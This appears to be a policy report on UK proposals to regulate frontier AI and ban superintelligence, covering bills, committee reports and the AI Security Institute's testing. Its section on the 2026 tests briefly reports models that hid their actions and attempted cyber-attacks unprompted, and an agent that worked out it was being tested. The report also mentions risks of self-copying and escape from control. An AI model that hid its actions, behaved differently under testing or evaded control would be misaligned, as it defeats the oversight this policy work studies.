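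The bill had not become law by the end of November. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reported that on 30 November, when Burnham gave evidence to MPs, the government still planned to pass it, and ITPro called it "upcoming" the next day. Since the government wants the bill and has a majority in the Commons, it will very probably become law this session.

### What ministers accepted and refused

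Under pressure, ministers accepted a power to learn about AI incidents, but not a shutdown power or the reference to superintelligence. Miller writes that the Hugging Face attack is widely seen as the reason for the new clause. The timing supports this, because Sobel's amendment failed a month before OpenAI disclosed the attack and the government introduced its own three months afterwards. ControlAI helped put AI on the bill's agenda, but the incidents probably did more to change the government's mind.

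The government has treated information sharing in much the same way. In June it defeated the Conservative Iain Duncan Smith's attempt to restrict information sharing with countries that do not guarantee fair trials. In October, Telecompaper reports, it promised to limit international sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes countries. Ministers can reject an opponent's amendment and later accept part of the argument in their own words. Campaigners therefore have a reason to keep proposing amendments even when they lose, as long as ministers can adopt a smaller change without giving up their policy.

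A kill switch is harder to adopt in a partial form. Many organisations share a large data centre, so turning one off could disrupt the hospitals and banks that the bill is meant to protect. Sobel's text reduced this problem by letting ministers stop only the AI system. A British switch also could not turn off a model running in Virginia, and Narayan says that other countries are developing much of the technology Britain depends on. The government also wants companies to build data centres, which gives it a reason to avoid a new power to close them.

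Opponents can also point to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations in a serious emergency. These might include an order to shut down a data centre. Sobel's supporters can fairly reply that an order is useful only if somebody can carry it out in time, and that the Act does not make operators install a switch or practise using it. The strongest part of his amendment was therefore the preparation it required, and ministers could still adopt that requirement without giving themselves a new shutdown power.

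### Could regulations turn the Act into a ban?

A future government might use Part 3 to restrict AI without a new Act. Ministers could regulate further "essential activities" and then impose security requirements on the businesses involved. They might, for example, require hospitals to keep a person in control of any AI agent that can alter patient records. Strict enough requirements could amount to a ban on using certain agents in essential services.

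Ministers would struggle to use the bill's delegated powers to impose a general ban on developing superintelligence. Courts expect ministers to use such powers for the purpose Parliament granted them, and the bill's purpose is to keep important services running safely. A minister would have to argue that building superintelligence was an essential activity whose computer systems needed protection, and then prohibit it. Judges also expect clear words in an Act before they accept that ministers can create a serious criminal offence by regulation.

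Sobel's amendment supports this reading. It expressly added shutdown powers to the list of what regulations under clause 29 could do, evidently because his drafters did not want to rely on the existing wording. A crime of developing superintelligence would go much further than an emergency shutdown.

Part 4 directions could be more useful in an individual case. If a regulated data centre were hosting an AI system that threatened national security, ministers might be able to order the data centre to stop. But they would have to know about the system and justify the direction on the facts. Another laboratory could do the same work abroad, or in a private facility too small for the bill to cover, without breaking any general rule.

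Peers have also been wary of letting ministers widen their own powers. In UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), Clement-Jones responded to a recommendation from the Lords committee that examines delegated powers. He proposed removing ministers' power to change by regulation how far they must consult and answer to Parliament over a code of practice. If peers object to ministers relaxing the rules for a code of practice, they would be very unlikely to let ministers create a major crime by regulation. A government that wanted to ban superintelligence would need a new Act with its own offence and a definition that a court could apply.

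## The government's promised frontier AI bill

Before taking office in 2024, Labour promised a law to regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI models, but ministers have still not introduced one. Regulating these companies is different from banning superintelligence. In the absence of a government bill, two parliamentary committees proposed their own laws in autumn 2026, and one of them recommended a prohibition.

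### What Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto, quoted by LabourList, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Its stated aim was "safe development and use", so Labour expected the companies to keep developing such models.

The King's Speech of 17 July 2024 was more cautious. The government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The speech did not name an AI bill, so ministers had no formal deadline for preparing one.

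Ministers never published a draft bill. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave the clearest outline in November 2024, when he said a law would turn companies' voluntary agreements on testing into legal duties and give AISI more independence from ministers. He expected to legislate in 2025.

A law enforcing what companies had already agreed could have stopped a particular model from being developed or deployed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers agreed to set limits on severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not stay within those limits. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* argues that the Seoul principles could largely meet the need for safety rules on the models themselves. But each company sets its own limits under the agreement, so one that believed it could control superintelligence could have carried on developing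 it.

Specialists also disagreed about whether the bill should create a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described a debate over whether to leave that to a second bill, because safety standards were still immature, and perhaps give ministers interim powers. In published evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a witness said the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and feared that this would be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. A focus on future models suits people worried about superintelligence, but nothing ministers said suggested that they meant to ban such models.

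### How the bill slipped

Lord Holmes recalled in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* that people had expected a draft bill by the end of 2024. None appeared, and Kyle's date of 2025 also passed without one. Ministers usually explained the delay that year by saying they were still refining their proposals and would consult on them. The LabourList article, by a Labour author, instead blamed "competing priorities".

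The consultation was also late. Holmes wrote that the government had announced one in autumn 2025 but had published nothing by the following March. The committee's witness had heard rumours of a delay into the new year. In a Westminster Hall debate in December 2025, Kanishka Narayan defended the government's approach, saying it had to balance growth and safety and "remain adaptable in the face of inevitable AI change" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A week earlier, in a written answer about superintelligence on Parallel Parliament, he had promised further steps "where required". Between 2024 and the end of 2025, the question had shifted from when the government would legislate to whether it needed to.

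The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not include the bill, as Holmes had predicted. A week later Narayan again cited AISI and regulation at the point of use, and added that the government was developing an AI testing industry, according to Westminster Brief. Parallel Parliament records that a critic in the Lords said on 4 June that one of the government's arguments was that it was too soon to legislate, and replied that waiting had produced only "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action".

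Holmes thought that ministers had wrongly convinced themselves they must choose between innovation and regulation. His counterexample was the British "sandbox" for financial technology, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Almost 100 other jurisdictions have copied it. He also pointed out that the government had said frontier AI needed primary legislation. That position is hard to reconcile with leaving frontier AI out of a programme of 37 bills.

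Ministers had some support from outside their party. In the same Lords debate, a member of the last Conservative government opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing regulators to apply common principles, according to Parallel Parliament. The speaker also praised AISI, which that government had founded.

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack, but neither event revived the bill. In August Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider making companies test models before deployment if it had to. He did not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. He also said only Britain and the United States had access to frontier models before their release.

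Narayan's written statement to Parliament on 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced his bill, listed no frontier AI bill. When the government rejected a kill switch later that month, a spokesperson said that blocking models in Britain would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing them (Nation.Cymru, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). Officials were considering "further targeted interventions", provided these were proportionate. If Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, as reported, the early access Narayan had praised in August depended on a company's goodwill, which gave him a stronger reason to legislate.

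Breese instead attributed the lack of progress to politicians being torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with the harm AI already does. A bill on frontier models would do little about existing harm, so its supporters have to compete for time with people who want rules on deepfakes, chatbots or automated decisions about benefits.

Most of the critics who explain the delay want a bill, and none of them had access to the government's internal discussions. But ministers' own reasons have changed. They first said that drafting was unfinished, then that the government needed flexibility, and later they doubted that a bill was necessary. The government therefore seems to have stopped treating its promise as binding, rather than simply falling behind on the bill.

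### Narayan's case against a bill

At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. Breese reports that Narayan said Britain does not have the energy or data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

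Neither reason amounts to a ban. More investment could end the shortage of power and data centres, and the government wants that investment.

Copyright matters because developers train language models on large amounts of text, much of which belongs to other people. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has a licence to use. If it copies other material in Britain, the owners can sue, but the state is unlikely to prosecute. Liability doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is, so a company that bought all the necessary rights could build superintelligence without infringing copyright.

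Copyright law also has limited reach. Getty Images sued Stability AI for copying its photographs to train an image generator, but by the trial Getty accepted that it had no evidence of any training in the UK and dropped that part of the claim. A developer can avoid the same claim by training its model abroad and offering it to British customers.

If Narayan were right, Britain would lose almost nothing by passing a statutory ban, because the ban would prohibit only what was already illegal. His claim therefore supports writing the ban into law more than it supports leaving it out.

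In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, which started with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that the government needs institutions with "deep expertise" as well as new laws. A superintelligence ban would likewise be of little use if officials could not tell which systems it covered.

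But an Act of Parliament created the inspectorate and gave its inspectors the power to enter mills and enforce the rules. AISI has the expertise but lacks such powers. The history therefore supports giving AISI or another body a legal role at least as strongly as it supports waiting.

### The human rights committee's AI law

The Joint Committee on Human Rights began its inquiry in July 2025, more than a year before its chair, Alex Sobel, introduced his bill. It received over 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, is largely about existing harms, such as deepfake sexual images, the profiling of prisoners, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason.

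The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that British law deals with AI mainly when somebody uses it. This leaves users responsible for faults that only the designers could have prevented. If a council buys a system that wrongly flags people for benefit fraud, the council may have to answer for it even though it could not see how the system worked. The committee also points out that regulators have no power to test a system before release or to block it.

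The committee wants an AI bill that sets stricter duties for riskier systems. A system that posed a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy it, while party-planning software would face few rules. Every company in the supply chain would have to check for such risks. A single independent regulator would write codes of practice, monitor companies and punish violators, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Rijo adds that the regulator could take a system off the market.

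The committee lists AI practices that would be illegal under any conditions, including subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and the misuse of biometric data. The list also covers developing or providing very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, that risk "widespread and very serious harm, including the capacity to evade effective human control".

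This is a superintelligence ban from a committee with Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and crossbench members. Lord Alton, a crossbench peer, chaired the meeting where the committee agreed the text, with ten members present, which suggests that Sobel did not simply use his role to write his own bill into the report. The proposal is wider than Sobel's bill in that it also names AGI, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, although only systems that risk very serious harm would be illegal.

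The recommendation is much less developed than ControlAI's draft. The committee did not write any clauses and wants a public consultation to settle exactly what the law should prohibit. Ministers could use that consultation to narrow the ban or drop it. The recommendation is also easy to miss because the report's summary refers only to banning "the most dangerous uses of AI", and ITPro's examples are subliminal techniques and the misuse of profiling or biometric data.

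The government showed no sign of changing course when the report came out. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said the best guardrails were "things like the AI Safety Institute", using AISI's former name. Downing Street said AISI's work helped keep policy "grounded in evidence rather than speculation", according to LBC's *The UK 'needs access' to US and Chinese AI models*.

The government's formal reply was due within two months and came on 20 November. Ten days later Burnham put agreement on international principles first, and by 4 December ministers had still not introduced the bill the committee wanted.

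### The business committee's regulator

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of MPs chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, concentrated on frontier AI. It opened its inquiry on 13 October with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Later that day, it put their concerns to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The MPs agreed a report four weeks later, which is very fast for a select committee, and plan to publish more.

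The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) denies that Britain must choose between growth and safety. The committee used OECD estimates to calculate that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but argued that people would not adopt technology they did not trust.

The companies assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But they set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

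The committee identified ten gaps in the British system. The law does not define which risks are unacceptable. Nobody outside a company has a right to examine its models, verify its safety claims or see safety evidence before release, and companies do not have to report incidents. The state has too little control over training and internal use. It cannot halt a dangerous release and has no adequate safeguards for open-weight models, which nobody can reliably recall once others have copied them. Victims lack a clear route to compensation, and employees who raise the alarm lack protection.

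To close these gaps, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. It also wants a regulator separate from AISI, with powers to:

- require independent checks of a developer's safety claims
- pause high-risk training and testing
- delay or prohibit the deployment of a system
- suspend a service if the company cannot control the risks.

In addition to the bill, the committee recommends a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal offences for misusing AI, and an international convention. It says that international negotiations must not delay domestic safeguards, whereas Burnham wants international principles to come first.

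The report describes AI as outpacing the state's ability to manage it, yet its timetable is slow. The next session will probably not begin before late 2027, so the bill might not become law until 2028, and the regulator would still have to hire staff and write its rules.

### A power to halt a model compared with a ban

The committee's regulator could stop a company from training or releasing a model, but it would work differently from a superintelligence ban and would not necessarily remove the need for one.

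| | Business committee's regulator | ASI Security Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | Ministers, who answer to Parliament | Parliament, although the Home Secretary names the precursors |
| Who enforces it | The regulator | The courts, and the Home Secretary through suspension notices and emergency directions |
| Evidence | AISI's technical advice and independent checks of the developer's claims | Proof of an offence for a conviction, or reasonable belief for a suspension |
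| When it applies | During training, before release or afterwards | From the first activity designed to develop an ASI system |
| What could end it | Better control of the risk, or a change in the limits | A new Act of Parliament |

Suppose a laboratory in Cambridge wants to train a model that can do AI research without supervision, hoping it will design a superintelligent successor. Under the ASI Security Bill, the laboratory would commit an offence as soon as it started work designed for that purpose. Prosecutors would need evidence of the laboratory's plans, but they would not have to wait until the model existed or test it.

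Under the committee's system, the laboratory would first have to provide evidence that the project was safe. Independent evaluators would examine the evidence, AISI would advise on the technical risks, and the regulator could pause training if the safeguards were inadequate. The laboratory could resume once it had improved them. The committee also wants a new assessment whenever a system's abilities, safeguards or uses change materially, so the regulator could intervene again if, during training, the model unexpectedly learned to break into other computers.

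The regulator could in effect ban superintelligence if ministers set a requirement that no superintelligent system could meet. They might require a developer to prove before training that people could always shut the system down. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has said that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", Nation.Cymru reported. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. As long as developers lacked such a plan, a strict regulator would have to refuse permission. This would resemble the conditional prohibition that Ben Lake proposed in 2025.

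Such a limit would be easier to remove than a criminal offence. A new minister who was more optimistic about the technology, or more worried about falling behind China, could relax it without another Act of Parliament. The developer would also usually know more about its model than the regulator, and could spend heavily on arguing that the model was safe. Parliament could reduce both problems by writing the strictest limits into the Act and requiring developers to prove that they had complied.

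A regulator would deal better with dangerous systems that fell short of superintelligence. It could order extra safeguards or delay a release without accusing anyone of a crime, although the ASI Security Bill would give the Home Secretary some similar powers. A regulator that saw most projects before they started would probably learn more about them than prosecutors who became involved later. But a company determined to build superintelligence in secret would be unlikely to apply for permission, and the threat of prison might deter its staff more than that of a pause.

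Parliament could also combine licensing with prohibition. In an earlier brief, ControlAI proposed a regulator that would license frontier AI developers in three tiers once their models passed certain compute thresholds. The regulator would also prohibit dangerous capabilities, including autonomous self-improvement and the ability to break out of a controlled environment, and no developer could get permission for them.

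### A step towards a ban or a substitute for one

The strongest reason for supporters of a ban to want a government bill is that they could try to amend it. Unlike the cyber bill, a frontier AI bill would probably be broad enough in scope for an amendment making it an offence to build superintelligence, and ministers would provide the debating time. The LabourList article proposed putting a ban in the government's bill, with AISI enforcing it. Campaigners can now also cite a parliamentary committee that wants a similar prohibition in a government bill.

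Even a bill without a ban would create much of what a ban needs. Officials would gain access to models, and courts would become familiar with terms such as "high-risk training". If companies repeatedly failed to show that they could control their most advanced systems, the regulator's decisions would provide better evidence for a ban than predictions. A future government could then extend the existing law, which is quicker than designing a new enforcement system.

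There is also good reason to expect the bill to weaken the campaign, because ControlAI's statement asks only for binding regulation. If the government delivered that, many signatories could reasonably decide they had won.

Ministers could then easily answer continued calls for a ban by saying that the new regulator needed time to prove itself. Governments rarely return to a subject soon after passing a major Act on it. The suggestion that a frontier regulator could wait for a second bill now looks optimistic, because even the first bill has not appeared.

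A permission system could also create opponents of a later ban. A company that had spent hundreds of millions of pounds on meeting the regulator's conditions would resist a law that made its work illegal. Its investors could say, with some justification, that Parliament had told them they might build very powerful AI if they did it safely. Supporters of licensing would not regard this as a failure, because they think safe superintelligence could bring great benefits and the law should leave room for it. People who believe nobody will be able to control superintelligence would object that the law allowed companies to cause a catastrophe.

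A bill modelled on the business committee's report would probably take the place of a ban for several years, although it could prevent some of the same work if ministers set strict limits. A bill that followed the human rights committee's recommendations in full would itself be a superintelligence ban. The government prefers targeted measures, which makes the business committee's narrower version more likely, and ministers may try to avoid a general frontier bill by relying on the cyber bill and international standards. Without a general bill, campaigners would lose their best opportunity for an amendment, but they could still cite the broken manifesto promise, which is their easiest argument for winning over Labour MPs.

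## The AI Security Institute as a possible enforcer

Either a regulator or a ban would require someone to assess what frontier models can do. The AI Security Institute already has staff with that skill, but they have no legal power over the companies whose models they test, and they have not yet been asked to prove anything in a criminal trial.

### From the safety summit to the Cabinet Office

Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the UK's AI safety summit. According to Eastern Eye, critics feared that it would slow innovation or repeat tests that companies already ran. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments could run some national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For example, testing whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon relies on secrets that AI companies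 do not hold.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. The institute was then part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and is now part of the Cabinet Office. The renamed institute would focus on serious threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

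Kyle excluded bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit but kept the risk of people losing control of AI. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, he told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals who misused them. The narrower remit therefore still covers the loss of control that worries supporters of a superintelligence ban.

The institute has grown quickly. In May 2024 it had just over 30 staff in London and was about to open an office in San Francisco, near the main developers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Nine months later, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle described it as the largest government team in the world working on AI's capabilities and risks.

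AISI's American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press (2026). The AP puts that at roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, which would make AISI's budget around $80 million. The latest British Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but Downing Street did not say how much of this AISI would get.

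### Access by agreement

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can test models before their release because companies agree to provide them. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that AISI had examined 22 models, with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards or make them perform illicit tasks. Every model had weaknesses, but developers were not obliged to act on the findings.

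AISI cannot compel a company to submit a model or stop it from releasing one. No regulator can either, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out. If AISI discovered days before a model's release that it could disable a hospital's computers, AISI could warn the company and ministers but could not make the company delay the launch.

The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to let AISI test its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Anthropic had launched the model on 1 September for approved partners only. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, although similar American organisations did get access.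 Anthropic had not explained the decision when that article appeared. The government replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called this Anthropic's second refusal within a month. In October Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. He was confident that access would continue, but said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

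MPs had already raised the same worry. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* quotes its chair, Chi Onwurah, warning that Britain could lose access to technology "at the whim of its partners". After the Hugging Face attack, the committee also asked ministers, in a letter published by UK Parliament, whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

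A legal right to test models would solve only part of this problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling AI in Britain, but if the American government forbade a company from handing over a model, the company would have to leave the British market or break American law. A ban on developing superintelligence in the UK would be easier to enforce in this respect, because British inspectors could reach the laboratory, its staff and its records.

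### What the 2026 tests measure

AISI has published more about cybersecurity attack than about any other precursor skill in ControlAI's draft. One of its measures is the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete by itself, based on how long they would take a human expert. In December 2025 that length was doubling roughly every eight months, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, ITPro reported, and the strongest models released since have improved even faster.

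If models can manage a one-hour task now, a doubling time of eight months would take them to just under three hours in a year, and a doubling time of five months to more than five hours. But the AI Security Institute describes its own set of tasks as "narrow", so the trend may not hold for every kind of hacking.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find hidden data in a deliberately flawed practice system, and on simulated attacks that involve many linked steps. AISI found continued improvement on the challenges and significant improvement in the simulations. The simulations matter more for the bill because a model that links the steps without help is closer to acting "independently", as the draft requires.

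In AISI's earlier tests, models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025. A model also completed an expert-level task for the first time in 2025. People may need up to ten years' experience to complete such a task.

AISI's researchers also investigated what an AI agent could learn about its own test. They put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Despite their initial precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. This affects how far anyone can trust tests of precursor skills, because a model that can tell it is being tested might perform differently from how it would in ordinary use.

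Other tests cover parts of the remaining skills. AISI compares models with PhD-level experts at planning laboratory work in chemistry and biology, which is relevant to the draft bill's category of high-risk technology. It also has simplified tests of AI research and of whether a model could copy itself across computers. AISI calls any skill that leads towards a hazardous capability a "precursor", so a result with that label may not concern one of the bill's four precursors.

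In tests this summer, models attempted cyber-attacks, created fake identities and hid their actions, all without being told to, according to Eastern Eye. This behaviour is alarming, but it would not by itself make a model an ASI system. In court, the findings would be most useful as evidence that a developer had ignored a warning.

### From a test score to a conviction

Suppose prosecutors charge a British laboratory whose model has become better at hacking. AISI could testify that the model broke into certain practice networks without human help and that the previous model could not. That would be good evidence of the skill because, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, a completed task sets a lower bound on a system's ability. But a model that fails a test might still succeed with better tools or more time. Tests are therefore more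 useful to a prosecutor who has to prove that a skill exists than to a regulator who has to decide whether a model is safe.

A "material" improvement would be harder to prove if the change were small. If the old model broke into 10 of 100 practice networks and the new one into 14, the gain could be luck. If each network counts as an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for the true change runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about 13. Luck would not plausibly explain a rise from 10 to 40.

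An official threshold would not remove the uncertainty. Ministers might decide that a model was too dangerous once it could complete half of the cyber tasks that take an expert a working week. Such tasks are expensive to build, so AISI might have only 20. If a model completed 11, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%, so a jury could hardly be sure that it was at least half.

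More tasks would narrow that range, but ministers would still need a reason to set the limit at a week instead of a day or a month. They would also struggle to predict when a model would cross it. A model that can now do one-day tasks would reach a one-week limit in about a year if task length doubled every five months, but in more than a year and a half if it doubled every eight.

Even a model well above the threshold would not necessarily be an ASI system. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can build a mock company network, but it cannot test an attack on the real armed forces, with their disconnected systems, backups and people. AISI's 2025 trends report noted that AI systems struggled in messy, realistic settings. Models have improved considerably since then, but prosecutors would still need military and intelligence experts to explain how a model that succeeded in a test could gain power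 over the state.

Prosecutors could skip this step on a charge of recklessness by relying on the draft's presumption of risk, so AISI's evidence might decide the case. That evidence would not be enough on its own to prove a charge of operating an ASI system.

AISI might not want to use its best evidence in a criminal trial. Prosecutors cannot rely on evidence that the defence is not allowed to see, and disclosing the tests could reveal security secrets or help other developers train their models to get a particular score. Defence lawyers would also question AISI's methods. Raconteur points out that safety institutes around the world use different tests, so some people argue that the results cannot establish whether a model is safe. OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of a common standard. A suspension notice would avoid many of these difficulties, because the Home Secretary would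 need only a reasonable belief.

Testing models would help least with the ban on automated AI research. Inspectors would have to check a laboratory's records and question its staff to find out whether a person had approved each important stage. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement. Inspectors would have to apply that distinction in laboratories where people and AI systems share most of the work.

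### The letter of 29 November

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, briefed Burnham about this kind of research on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). He asked them to publish the letter the next day and read parts of it to the Liaison Committee.

They wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of this accelerating. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. In their main conclusion, they wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain," that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and that the harm could be significant.

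The directors were firmer about existing safeguards. They found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They knew of no method that could fully ensure that models always act as their developers intend, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German news summary. They also thought that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

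Burnham's own phrase, "tipping point", sounds more definite than the conclusion he read out. But the concern was not new. In a January Lords debate recorded by Westminster Brief, a peer had quoted an AISI warning that the worst case was a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" over advanced AI.

If the signs come late, supporters of a ban have a stronger case for restricting automated AI research now, though not for any particular definition of superintelligence. Opponents can reply that AISI itself calls the risk highly uncertain, so it is a weak basis for life sentences and closer monitoring should come first. Press accounts of the letter do not report a recommendation either way.

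More testing may not settle the disagreement. *Underdetermination at the frontier*, by elsiejang1, quotes a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on a workshop with researchers from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The report describes a range of views, including that AI will progress rapidly to superintelligence and that it will improve more slowly and then plateau. The workshop concluded that it would be difficult to use evidence to decide between these views in advance. Parliament would probably have to decide whether to legislate before AISI could tell it which view was right.

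### Regulator or adviser

Before he introduced his bill, Alex Sobel proposed in LabourList that AISI should become the "regulator of choice" and enforce a ban on pursuing superintelligence, because of its technical expertise. A new regulator would take time to recruit staff and would compete for the same few specialists as AISI and the AI companies, which can pay far more. Giving AISI the job would avoid splitting those specialists between two public bodies.

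The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would rather keep AISI as an adviser to a separate regulator. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the committee was aware of how much AISI's work depends on voluntary cooperation and on attracting talented staff.

That cooperation is the main thing AISI could lose. Companies let its researchers examine unreleased models and discuss weaknesses with them, and Kyle called these partnerships the root of its work. An engineer who now tells AISI about a failed safeguard might say nothing if AISI could prosecute her employer, at least until the company's lawyers had approved her statement. Britain already separates investigation from enforcement in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash without assigning blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority enforces the rules.

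AISI also helps companies improve their products. It is working with Microsoft on testing safeguards, and Burnham has offered AISI's services to other developers. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) presented AISI as a place where researchers could study dangers without the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. But if AISI had advised on a safeguard that later failed, it would have a conflict of interest when deciding whether to punish the company.

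The case for keeping AISI out of enforcement to protect its cooperation with companies weakened in September, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it even though AISI had no power to punish the company. Staying out of enforcement therefore does not guarantee access. Creating a separate regulator would not fully reassure companies, because they would know that AISI's findings could lead to a suspension. Parliament would have to decide which findings AISI must pass to the regulator and which it may keep confidential. It could also give AISI a legal right to test models while leaving penalties to the regulator, which would make access less dependent on companies' goodwill.

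Sobel's position may have changed too. As chair of the human rights committee, he called in September for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement", and the committee wants that regulator to be a new independent body, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. AISI would be a poor fit because discrimination is one of the committee's main concerns and Kyle removed bias from AISI's remit. AISI also sits within the Cabinet Office, under ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain.

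AISI is a more natural choice for a law confined to superintelligence, but it would still need different staff. Enforcing ControlAI's draft would mean tracing the customers of compute suppliers, searching company records and interviewing engineers under caution. Financial regulators and the National Crime Agency have more people with these skills than a research institute does.

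## Google DeepMind and the government's growth policy

Google DeepMind is the only leading frontier AI developer with its headquarters in the UK. Enforcing a superintelligence ban would therefore involve inspecting few British laboratories, and supporters can argue that a ban would cost the country little. But American companies are expanding their frontier research in London, and ministers are counting on AI investment for economic growth.

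### Google DeepMind's role within Google

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London, and Google bought it in 2014 for an estimated $650 million, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, a Californian laboratory, to form Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. Parliament can regulate what Google DeepMind's staff do in London, but Google's American parent company, Alphabet, decides how much to spend there.

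Google DeepMind had about 2,000 staff in the UK in February 2026, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reported that in May two unions asked to represent about 1,000 people at DeepMind's London office. Both figures could be right, because unions can seek recognition for part of a workforce. Google's London campus has room for about 7,000 people, but many of the people there work on products such as Search and YouTube.

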